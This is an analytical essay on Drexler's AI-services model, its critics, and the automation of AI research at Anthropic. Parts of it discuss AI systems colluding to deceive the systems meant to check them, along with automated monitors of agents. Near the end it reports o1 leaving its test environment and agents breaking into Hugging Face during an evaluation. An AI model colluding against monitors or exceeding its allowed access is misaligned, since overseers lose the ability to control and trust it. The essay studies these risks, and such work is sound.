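Part of the safety case depends on AI systems checking one another. Adding more systems would provide no protection if superintelligent systems colluded to deceive their users. Drexler argues that developers can avoid the conditions that collusion depends on. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and can succeed even if some of them refuse to take part.

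Developers can make it harder for AI systems to collude. They can use many systems with different training, information and goals, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' proposals. They can use fixed versions with no memory of earlier problems, so the systems can't develop a tacit agreement over time. They can also arrange the work so that a single honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

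If n critics each independently join a deception with probability p, the probability that all of them join is pⁿ. Even if p is 90%, this falls to about 12% with 20 critics and 0.5% with 50. But if the critics are copies of one system with the same flaw, they will all join or all refuse, and the probability stays at 90% however many there are. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion. His conclusion that collusion can "readily be avoided" therefore depends on whether developers can produce systems that really differ, and whether they will pay for more than one.

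He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer from very little information that others like them exist, and decide to cooperate without communicating. He answers that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching them, which makes deception a poor strategy.

### The risks that remain

Drexler devotes a chapter to what could go wrong even if he is right about services. The most direct danger is that comprehensive services include building AGI agents, and better development tools make these easier to create, including ones whose goals conflict with people's. He hopes that people would by then have equally advanced security and advice services to defend against a new agent, which depends on those services being in place first.

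Criminals and hostile governments could misuse services that work as intended. For example, attackers as well as defenders could use a service that finds weaknesses in software. Even without malice, a service that helps one company can destroy another's business, put people out of work or reduce their privacy. Drexler thinks these conflicts are political as well as technical, because both sides may have legitimate interests.

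Some services may harm the people who enjoy them. When Drexler was writing, companies already used AI to make games more addictive and to show people messages that appealed to them, whether or not they were true. The chatbot XiaoIce was trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. The limits that make a translation service safe provide little protection here, because each conversation is already a bounded task that the user has chosen.

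The last risk on Drexler's list is that connected services might together start to behave like an agent, although nobody designed them to. He says there is no bright line between agents and other systems, and recommends both engineering work on how to build stable and transparent systems and theoretical work on what dangerous agents would look like. Elsewhere in the report, he describes a simpler way to get a similar result on purpose, which is to give a system internet access and train it to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid, possibly with the help of other AI services.

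## How AI research done by AI is supposed to drive the change

Some of the services in Drexler's model do AI research, so the collection can improve how it grows. If AI tools take over part of that research, better tools arrive sooner and can take over more of it. Drexler thought this kind of loop could make progress in AI research extremely fast, and Karnofsky thought the same about science as a whole.

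The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured this happening inside a single self-improving agent.

### Recursive technology improvement

Drexler accepts Good's feedback loop but thinks it doesn't need such an agent. In his version, which he calls recursive technology improvement, AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools.

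AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. By 2017, some programs were already searching for the best settings for training a network, and others had found better network designs and better procedures for adjusting a network during training. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could make it much quicker to test an insight and combine it with others.

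Suppose a researcher testing an idea spends two weeks writing the code and two more running the experiment and studying the results. If a coding tool cuts the coding to two days, she can test about 21 ideas a year instead of 13, and one of the extra eight may be a better way to train coding tools.

Drexler assumes that AI can gradually take over every human task, which is nearly as demanding an assumption as HLMI. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI research requires much less, because machines only have to get better at that research and don't have to do all of it. Drexler warned that thinking only about full automation would distract people from the effects of partial automation, which come first.

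He also argues that a self-improving agent would be harder to build than a set of tools. The agent would need all the tools' research abilities, and putting them in one system wouldn't make them simpler. Its developers would also have to integrate these abilities tightly and enable the agent to act on its own. This argument is persuasive if developers have to build each ability separately, but weaker if one model acquires most of them from the same training, because integrating them then takes little extra work.

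### Keeping people outside the loop

If people slow the research loop down, competing developers have a reason to remove them. Drexler replies that people can participate in the research, guide it or monitor it, and that only participation, which means doing some of the work inside the loop, has to cause delays. Someone who approves every experiment by hand is participating. Someone who reviews results each month and moves computing power toward promising methods is guiding the research. Someone monitoring it might watch for unexpected abilities or unusual flows of information and step in if something looks dangerous.

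He adds that the loop produces algorithms, training methods and research tools, which need not affect the outside world directly. Developers use these outside the loop to build applications that do affect the world directly, so people can work closely on the applications without slowing the loop.

This depends on guidance and monitoring keeping pace with development. If the tools produce a new generation every month and a safety review takes three months, either development has to pause for each review or the reviewers are always checking systems that newer ones have replaced. Drexler doesn't discuss what monitoring would have to detect or how people should respond.

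Anthropic has responded by automating most of the monitoring. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system checks records of the agents' work afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of them. Human review therefore doesn't delay the loop much, but reviewers depend on automated systems to find the 50 cases that matter most.

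### Karnofsky's route through science

One condition in Karnofsky's longer 2016 definition was AI that could do the work of human scientists unaided. He didn't expect such AI to work alone, because scientists and AI together might make faster progress. He set the standard that high to distinguish such AI clearly from the research tools of 2016.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky named this kind of AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He defined it as AI, whether one system or a collection, that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He introduced the term partly to keep clear of debates about AGI, since he thought something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

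He began with a deliberately unrealistic way to build it, in which an AI plays a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include reading papers and designing experiments, and human judges score how much it speeds up progress. A more practical approach would train different AIs to write papers, criticize designs and plan manufacturing. Others would learn to judge originality or spot errors, and their judgments would help train the AIs that write papers. "Manager" AIs could then divide up the work. Some systems might also acquire general skills, such as learning from textbooks, and then pick up a new science from relatively few examples, as a student does.

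Karnofsky expected AI's research abilities to come from more than one project. Companies would develop different systems for different customers until some set of them could together do everything in research that had once required a person.

The feedback works through the number of researchers. New ideas can support more people, who have more ideas, but the human population grows slowly. PASTA could copy itself, and its ideas could make the copies cheaper. For example, if 10,000 copies discover how to halve the cost of running a copy, the same budget pays for 20,000, which can look for the next saving. Systems only as good as people at research could therefore cause explosive progress. They might also edit themselves to become better researchers, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

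Neither route requires HLMI or a broadly capable system, because the AI only has to do research and many programs could share the work. PASTA covers more than Drexler's core loop, because much of science involves handling chemicals, cells or machinery, whereas most AI research takes place on computers. Software that automated all AI research but couldn't run a chemistry experiment would complete Drexler's loop without being PASTA, although it might help researchers develop the robots that PASTA would need.

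Drexler expects training for efficiency to remove behavior that doesn't help with the task, but Karnofsky thinks systems trained by trial and error might acquire goals that nobody intended. If a system's successes usually coincide with gaining control of more electricity, it might start to pursue electricity for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it had become quite powerful. Both a single agent and a collection of research systems could have this problem, so Drexler's argument that the loop doesn't need an agent doesn't rule it out.

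### When the loop speeds up and what limits it

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI makes research r times faster, but the next generation takes w times as much research to produce. The time between generations is then multiplied by w/r each time, so the loop keeps accelerating only if r is greater than w. If the first generation takes 12 months, r is 2 and w is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and about 7 months. If r is 1.5 and w is 2, they take 16 months and about 21.

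In the first case, the waits add up to at most 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many generations there are. Infinitely many generations in four years is impossible, so something outside this simple model must limit the speed, such as the work that AI doesn't speed up.

Let the whole of a research project take one unit of time, and let s be the share of that time spent on work that AI can do k times faster. That work now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The new total is (1 − s) + s/k, so the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

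1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that 80% instantly, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the project goes only 5 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
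| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last unautomated tasks matter far more than their original share of the work suggests. If AI did its share instantly, automating 90% of the work instead of 80% would double the maximum speed-up, and so would automating 99% instead of 98%. A company could automate most of its research with fairly modest results and then speed up sharply as it automated the rest. Until then, people spend more and more of their time on the remaining tasks. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the human tasks grow from 20% of the project's time to 71%.

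Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example from the company, where Claude produced code so quickly that human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. That relieves the bottleneck somewhat, but people still have to look for the rest.

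The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but people do more of the tasks that become easier. Anthropic's staff, for example, have used Claude to build exploratory tools and fix old problems that they would otherwise have left alone. Computing power is a more serious complication, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week, however quickly AI wrote the code. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his forecast. Nobody knows what happens to progress when there is far more AI talent than computing power to use it, and he thinks the loop could fizzle out or "go vertical".

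### Which research tasks AI can do

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI would take over. The researchers thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected automation to focus on coding in the near term.

Anthropic's experience fits that forecast. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

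Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so this result is not a reason to expect real training to become 52 times faster.

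In a more open-ended test of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Claude agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. But they used 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the researchers, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

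Judgment about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had made a bad choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic had selected moments when they chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

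### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Over 90% of the company's work reaches "collaborates" or higher on the index's six-level scale. At the next level, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude's share of AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, which would require AI to find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

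Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company concedes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work, as a share of paid tasks does. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modeled on O*NET, that would make different companies' figures easier to compare.

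Even a perfect index of this kind wouldn't measure speed. If 26% of research time became instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come partly from work that people and Claude do together.

### How much faster the research goes

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simple but unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In April, Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the public had almost no details of the survey and couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by the figure. Redwood wanted better surveys because surveys are among the best evidence available, especially about unreleased models. Anthropic later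 said the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier Anthropic survey, which it thought provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample and the framing of the questions, and it cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially well before it was fully automated.

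METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. It measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on a combined index of benchmarks, rather than relying on employees' opinions. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI.

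This is the best public evidence that the loop has begun to work, because it concerns the pace of progress itself. But the comparison assumes that ten points on the index represent the same amount of progress at the top as at the bottom, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed material was commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to know by how much. According to his summary, METR believes AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

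The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's broader estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He points out that the acceleration is harder to see from outside, since someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. METR could also include Anthropic's unreleased models.

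Employees' own estimates are far higher. Those using the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. The bottleneck formula reconciles 12 with 1.9 only if 52% of what determines progress depends on employees' productivity. In that case, even infinitely productive staff would speed up progress only about 2.1 times.

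Such a low limit fits poorly with METR's conclusion that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further acceleration. Employees may be overestimating their gains, and the newest model may have arrived too recently to affect much of the period METR measured. Outsiders can't easily resolve the question because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A doubled pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Progress could continue at twice its old rate without accelerating further, as it would if r and w were equal from now on. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, which makes further acceleration more likely. Several more generations would show whether the intervals between equal gains keep shrinking. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher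 by March 2028.

### Specialized tools or copies of one model

Anthropic's loop resembles Drexler's in overall structure. People still direct the research, and no agent rewrites itself while it works. Anthropic trains each new model as a separate product, and METR's report lists three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026.

The tools themselves are much less like the ones Drexler described. His examples from 2017 were separate programs that each searched for one thing, such as a better network design. At Anthropic, Claude writes and reviews code, runs experiments, judges the results and suggests what to try next. Specialized software presumably still does some of the work, but Anthropic mostly credits Claude for the gains. The 30,000 agents seem closer to a large staff of near-identical workers than to a collection of different specialists. Karnofsky's PASTA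 allows for either arrangement.

A copy of Claude that reviews one file and stops still performs a service by Drexler's definition. But copies share flaws, so a model that misses a certain kind of error when it writes code will probably miss it in review too. Some of Anthropic's measurements have the same weakness, because Claude judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded.

Relying on one general model may also make the loop faster. A better version of Claude can improve coding, review and the choice of experiments at the same time, while improving a specialized tool removes only one bottleneck.

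## Whether AI services stay separate and bounded

Anthropic uses one general model for coding, review and experiments, and several critics of Drexler's services model expected AI to develop this way. They doubted that many separate services would remain once one system could learn to do everything. They also doubted that services would stay bounded, because customers might prefer agents that keep working toward a goal without further instructions. Either doubt could be right without the other, since a general model can treat every request as a bounded task and a specialized trading program can pursue profit indefinitely.

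### Whether one system learns better than many

In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection based on the history of deep learning. Engineers once built image-recognition programs in separate stages, which might find edges, combine them into shapes, and match the shapes to objects. A network trained "end to end" learns the whole process at once from labeled images, and usually does better. Shah had seen the same change in language processing and thought it was under way in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it.

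Drexler answered that end-to-end training can produce a very good component, but a useful service usually needs several components. Shah's examples don't settle whether services will stay separate, because they show the benefit of merging the stages of one task. A network trained end to end to recognize images is still an image-recognition service. For one system to displace many, training it on different tasks would also have to help.

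In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo gave reasons to think that AI services would not stay separate. People use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, it is probably more efficient to build those abilities once. A single system that could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does would also avoid the need to train a new service for each one.

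Ngo also argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. As he wrote his comments, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised it often, and drew on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. He accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but thought people weren't clever enough to specify the best ones. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the brain is one, and a combination of services can be as dangerous as any other agent.

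He summed up his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, presented Drexler with a starker version. Soares expected that either the separate systems would all lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would have enough of it to pose the whole problem of controlling an AGI. His version assumes that intelligence has a heart, which a system either has or lacks. If ability comes in many partly independent pieces, as Drexler thinks, useful systems may exist between these extremes.

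Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates Drexler's side with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun, each better at its job than any body. The analogy works for abilities that interfere with each other, as a crane's arm would slow down a car, but it works less well when one ability improves another, as knowing chemistry helps in translating chemistry textbooks.

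Alexander also doubted that specialized training could cover tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which presumably comes from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agreed that such tasks might need systems that reason across many domains and learn as they go. These systems would be much less specialized, but Drexler maintained that they would still be services and needn't be agents.

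### The comparison with firms

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), thought the critics were repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who predicted that capitalism would concentrate production in a few giant firms. Most scholars no longer expect that, even without regulation. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. It buys the rest from smaller suppliers, which are usually more efficient.

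The same reasoning suggests where AI services would merge. A hospital can keep its appointment system separate from its scan-reading system because the two exchange little more than a name and a time. Diagnosis and treatment are harder to separate because almost anything about the patient may matter to both.

Coordination also gets harder as the number of services grows. If each of n services has to work directly with every other, the developers need n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 190 for 20 services. A central coordinator reduces this to 20, but it has to understand all 20 services well enough to use them, which brings back some of the generality that the developers removed from the services.

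Hanson also complained that people who worry about AI tend to dismiss the history of software, in which beginners badly overestimate how easily they can build large programs without much structure. He pointed out that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and he expected larger ones to need more. He was right about the structure, since many large language models now divide their work among internal experts, much like the Google translation system that Drexler cited. But developers train these experts together and sell them as one model, so internal structure hasn't led to separate services.

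The comparison with firms has another weakness. Large firms are inefficient partly because managers don't know what their employees know and have to motivate them. These problems don't obviously apply to the parts of a neural network. Peter McCluskey, a programmer whose review of Drexler's report Hanson quotes, similarly thought that dividing a system into modules mattered less in machine learning than in ordinary software.

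### What foundation models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 was an early foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report didn't discuss such models, and by 2023 this omission had become a serious objection to it. Training every service from scratch makes sense if training takes little computing power, but wastes an enormous amount if each service needs to learn much of the same material.

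Suppose training a system from scratch for one task costs C, while a shared model costs B to train and A to adapt to each task. For n tasks, separate systems cost nC and the shared model costs B + nA. In a deliberately extreme example, C is $1 trillion, B is $999 billion and A is $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One shared model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
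| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Companies using separate systems for different tasks would automate the most profitable tasks first and might take decades to reach the rest. If they relied on a shared model instead, they would automate almost nothing until someone had built it, but could then automate a great deal very quickly. Progress could be more gradual in practice, because each generation of models has been only somewhat more general than the last.

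Only a few companies can afford to train the best shared models, so thousands of businesses may sell specialized services that all depend on the same few suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's model could then spread to services throughout the economy. But a government can supervise a few large developers more easily than thousands of small ones.

Drexler conceded much of this when he revisited his model in 2023. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but found that one general technology could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He said this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a unified system would be much more complicated to build. But he also thought general models made specialization easier, because developers can give a model a focused role through further training or just through instructions. He saw this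 as consistent with his advice to think about what service a system provides before how it works inside.

This defense is fair, since Drexler always distinguished a service from its implementation, but it weakens some of his safety arguments. He suggested that training for efficiency would remove abilities a translation service didn't need. A translation service built on a general model has a narrow role but may also be able to write malicious code, and little more than its training, its instructions and its lack of access to other computers may stop it from doing so.

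### Small models, large models and copies

General models now lead tests of paid work, but those tests don't include a well-designed collection of specialized systems. The results therefore show that general models are the best single systems available, but they don't show whether such a collection could do better. Other kinds of neural network are also still used for work such as designing proteins and controlling robots, as Drexler expected in 2023.

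The cost of using a model also gives companies a reason to specialize. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) reported that much smaller models trained for particular tasks could outperform large language models on those tasks. Suppose a company pays 2 cents per request to a general model, and could spend $45,000 to train a small model that does the same job for 0.2 cents. The small model would save 1.8 cents per request and pay for itself after 2.5 million requests. A translation company might handle that many requests in a day, but a firm that wants advice on one unusual lease never will. Specialized models should be most common for tasks that recur constantly, with general models handling everything else.

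Companies can also combine the two. If the small model tries every request first and passes the hardest 20% to the general model, the average cost is

0.2 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.6 cents

or 70% less than using the general model for everything. The saving depends on the small model recognizing which requests are too hard for it. Such an arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that the small models may have learned their task from the large one and can't replace it.

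Teams of agents built from one model are further from his original picture. One copy of Claude might write a program while another reviews it and a third tests it. The copies have different roles but nearly the same abilities, so the benefit comes mainly from working in parallel and looking at the work afresh. Suppose a program has 100 errors and a reviewer misses 10. A second, independent reviewer who also misses 10% would leave about one. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and 8 of the 10 missed errors are of a kind neither can detect, at least 8 will remain.

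Drexler recommends deliberately making systems different to protect against collusion, and this also helps with unintentional mistakes. Developers can vary the copies' instructions and training, or buy the reviewer from another company. Separately built services would differ anyway, but developers who use copies of a single model have to choose to introduce these differences, at extra expense.

### Patchwork AGI

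Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, proposed that general ability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They called this patchwork AGI. Suppose a company asks one agent for a report on a possible new factory. The agent can plan the report but can't read engineering drawings, so it hires an agent that can. That agent hires another to estimate construction costs, and a fourth checks local law. Together they might produce a report that none of them could have written alone.

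A patchwork of AI agents is close to CAIS, since the group is more general than any member. But Drexler emphasized services with definite tasks, often arranged by developers. A patchwork could form among agents owned by different companies, without anyone designing or even noticing the whole. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal what the group could do, so Tomašev and colleagues want safety work to cover the network too, including the rules by which agents trade with each other.

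Foundation models count partly against the hypothesis. Cooperation adds new abilities only if the agents have different ones, and a strong general model may already be able to read the drawings, estimate the costs and check the law. A team of copies would finish sooner but might not be able to do much more. But agents can also differ in ways unrelated to intelligence. If one has access to a company's bank account and another to its machines, together they could do things that neither could do alone.

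### Why tools might become agents

Karnofsky once proposed that advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would score best by some measure, then shows the user the result. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. Karnofsky thought tools were a promising way to get the benefits of advanced AI safely, because programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action.

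Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this arrangement is unstable. Branwen points out that people want to be at their destination without having to drive, rather than to be given directions. Waiting for a person also slows a system down. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program cannot become more than twice as fast while the person remains involved.

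People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players used chess programs during their games. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess suits this argument unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. When a town wants a new park, its residents have to decide what kind of park they want, and removing them from the process wouldn't speed up that decision.

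Branwen also argues that agents are better at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose what to look at next. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a bug, and an engineer can test for the bug in the program as it stood after any change. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs 1,023 to be sure of finding the change responsible. She needs only 10 if she can choose each test after seeing the last result, because testing the middle version each time halves the number of changes that could be responsible (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

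Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing except report its findings, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also concerns only performance, and a company may reasonably choose a slightly worse system that can't spend the company's money.

A program that searches for a bug can choose its own actions and still stop after 10 tests. Branwen's argument is therefore strong evidence that useful systems will choose their own actions, but much weaker evidence that they need open-ended goals. Drexler never denied that useful systems will act this way, since his model includes agents with bounded tasks.

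Drexler added in 2023 that language models acquire much of their ability by predicting existing text, so a system can learn a great deal without acting. This doesn't make them safe, because much of that text records people pursuing goals. Branwen had considered the risk of a tool learning to behave like an agent mostly theoretical, until GPT-3 imitated agents so well. Drexler similarly said that language models could readily play agents with dangerous goals, depending on their instructions, and called this far from reassuring.

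### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

In later work, Drexler proposes delegating large projects to "open agencies" instead of to one agent. In an open agency, people provide guidance, and AI systems make the plans and carry them out. For example, a city that wants to replace its water pipes might ask several systems to propose plans and others to look for flaws in them. City officials would choose a plan, and further systems would carry it out in stages, each with its own budget. Other systems would compare the results with the plan.

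In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler rejects the assumption that people must be able to trust an AI smarter than they are. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of two years of articles, says that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and that people can direct it through structured workflows. This would let people use very capable systems for ambitious work without making any one system responsible for the outcome.

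Open agencies answer part of Branwen's economic argument, because officials can approve a plan without approving every action. But human review still takes time. McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people check that each smaller goal is compatible with human welfare. He guessed that these checks might delay a cure by hours to months compared with using an AGI agent. He hadn't found a realistic case in which the delay created a strong incentive to use the agent, but he thought this one was close enough to be unsettling.

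Alexander had a similar difficulty. If people who supervise services get less done than an agent would, someone will eventually want to build the agent. He knew that Drexler disagreed but didn't understand why. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's recent articles, lists important questions that he says little about, including when people would want agents and the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford. These omissions are substantial because his model has been challenged most on these two points.

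### How a bounded task can have unbounded effects

A bounded service, which stops when its task is done, can still cause harm through what it produces. In the comments on Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service stops once it has produced the plan, but the plan might work by deceiving people who would try to stop it, or even by causing human extinction. People who read such a plan could reject it, but Dai imagined that someone in a hurry to build an AGI had changed the service to write plans for machines to carry out directly.

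Shah replied that the danger would then be in the plan rather than the service, which he thought would make it easier to find and fix, though he couldn't really say why. People could also ask for a plan based on a sensible reading of their request instead of a literal one. Dai said he only vaguely understood this reply, and asked whether Drexler had failed to argue convincingly for an important point. Shah agreed that the point was important, and thought Drexler had offered arguments for his position, but not ones strong enough that everyone should accept it.

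Coordination raises a similar problem. Ngo thought individual services could plausibly be bounded, but was less sure about the system in charge of them. To combine services for new tasks, that system would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

He also expected companies to remove people gradually. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or on how another system implements it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then connect the two systems and tell them to maximize shareholder value. No single step would have to look like a decision to build an AGI agent. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

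Whether services stay within the limits Drexler describes depends partly on how developers train them. Suppose a news service can write an accurate summary, worth 10 points now and 10 next month, or a sensational one, worth 8 points now and 14 next month because readers come back. If training gives next month's points a weight of g, the accurate summary scores 10 + 10g and the sensational one scores 8 + 14g. The sensational summary scores higher if g is more than 0.5. If g is zero, training doesn't reward the service for influencing what readers do next month.

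Alexander's readers debated this kind of case in the comments on his review. One argued that a tool becomes more like an agent if its developer keeps retraining it on data that its own output has affected. David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on the subject, replied that developers have a lot of control over whether a system has an incentive to shape the future, and can build systems that have none. He still thought that agent-like behavior might emerge in systems nobody intended as agents. Shah raised the related difficulty that a system with an external memory could learn and plan as it works, even after its training has finished.

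Some systems have also gone beyond their assignments within a single task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that OpenAI's model o1 left its test environment to repair a broken test. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. The incident shows that an assignment with a clear end doesn't limit how agents try to complete it. But the agents may have had no goals beyond the assignment, and tighter limits on their access might have stopped them.

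By the usual definition, a service has a bounded task and bounded resources. An agent that can reach other people's computers has more resources than its developer meant to provide, so it no longer fits the definition, regardless of its instructions. The agent is therefore not a counterexample to the definition, but the definition becomes harder to apply, because a developer may not learn that the resources were unbounded until the agent has used them.

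### The commercial turn to agents

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its developers don't intend it. The commercial claim is hard to dispute, since companies now sell agents that write software, browse websites and complete projects that would take a person hours.

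These products mostly fall between the pictures that Drexler and his critics had in mind. For example, when a customer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, the agent decides which files to read, what to change and when to run the tests, then reports back and stops. It acts much more independently than a translation service but doesn't pursue an open-ended goal.

The time limit that Drexler relied on provides less protection as companies give agents longer tasks. An agent that translates a sentence has almost no opportunity to do anything else, but one that works on a research project for a week may need to use several computers, buy services and deal with obstacles that nobody anticipated. The project still has an end, but the agent can reach it in an enormous number of ways.

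Customers can also make a bounded agent open-ended without the developer's help. A shop owner might tell an agent every morning to increase that day's sales, and let it read its notes from previous days. Each assignment lasts one day, but together they direct the agent to increase sales indefinitely. The agent's training and the contents of its notes, not the length of each assignment, determine whether it begins to sacrifice today's sales for next month's.

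### How much of the services model remains

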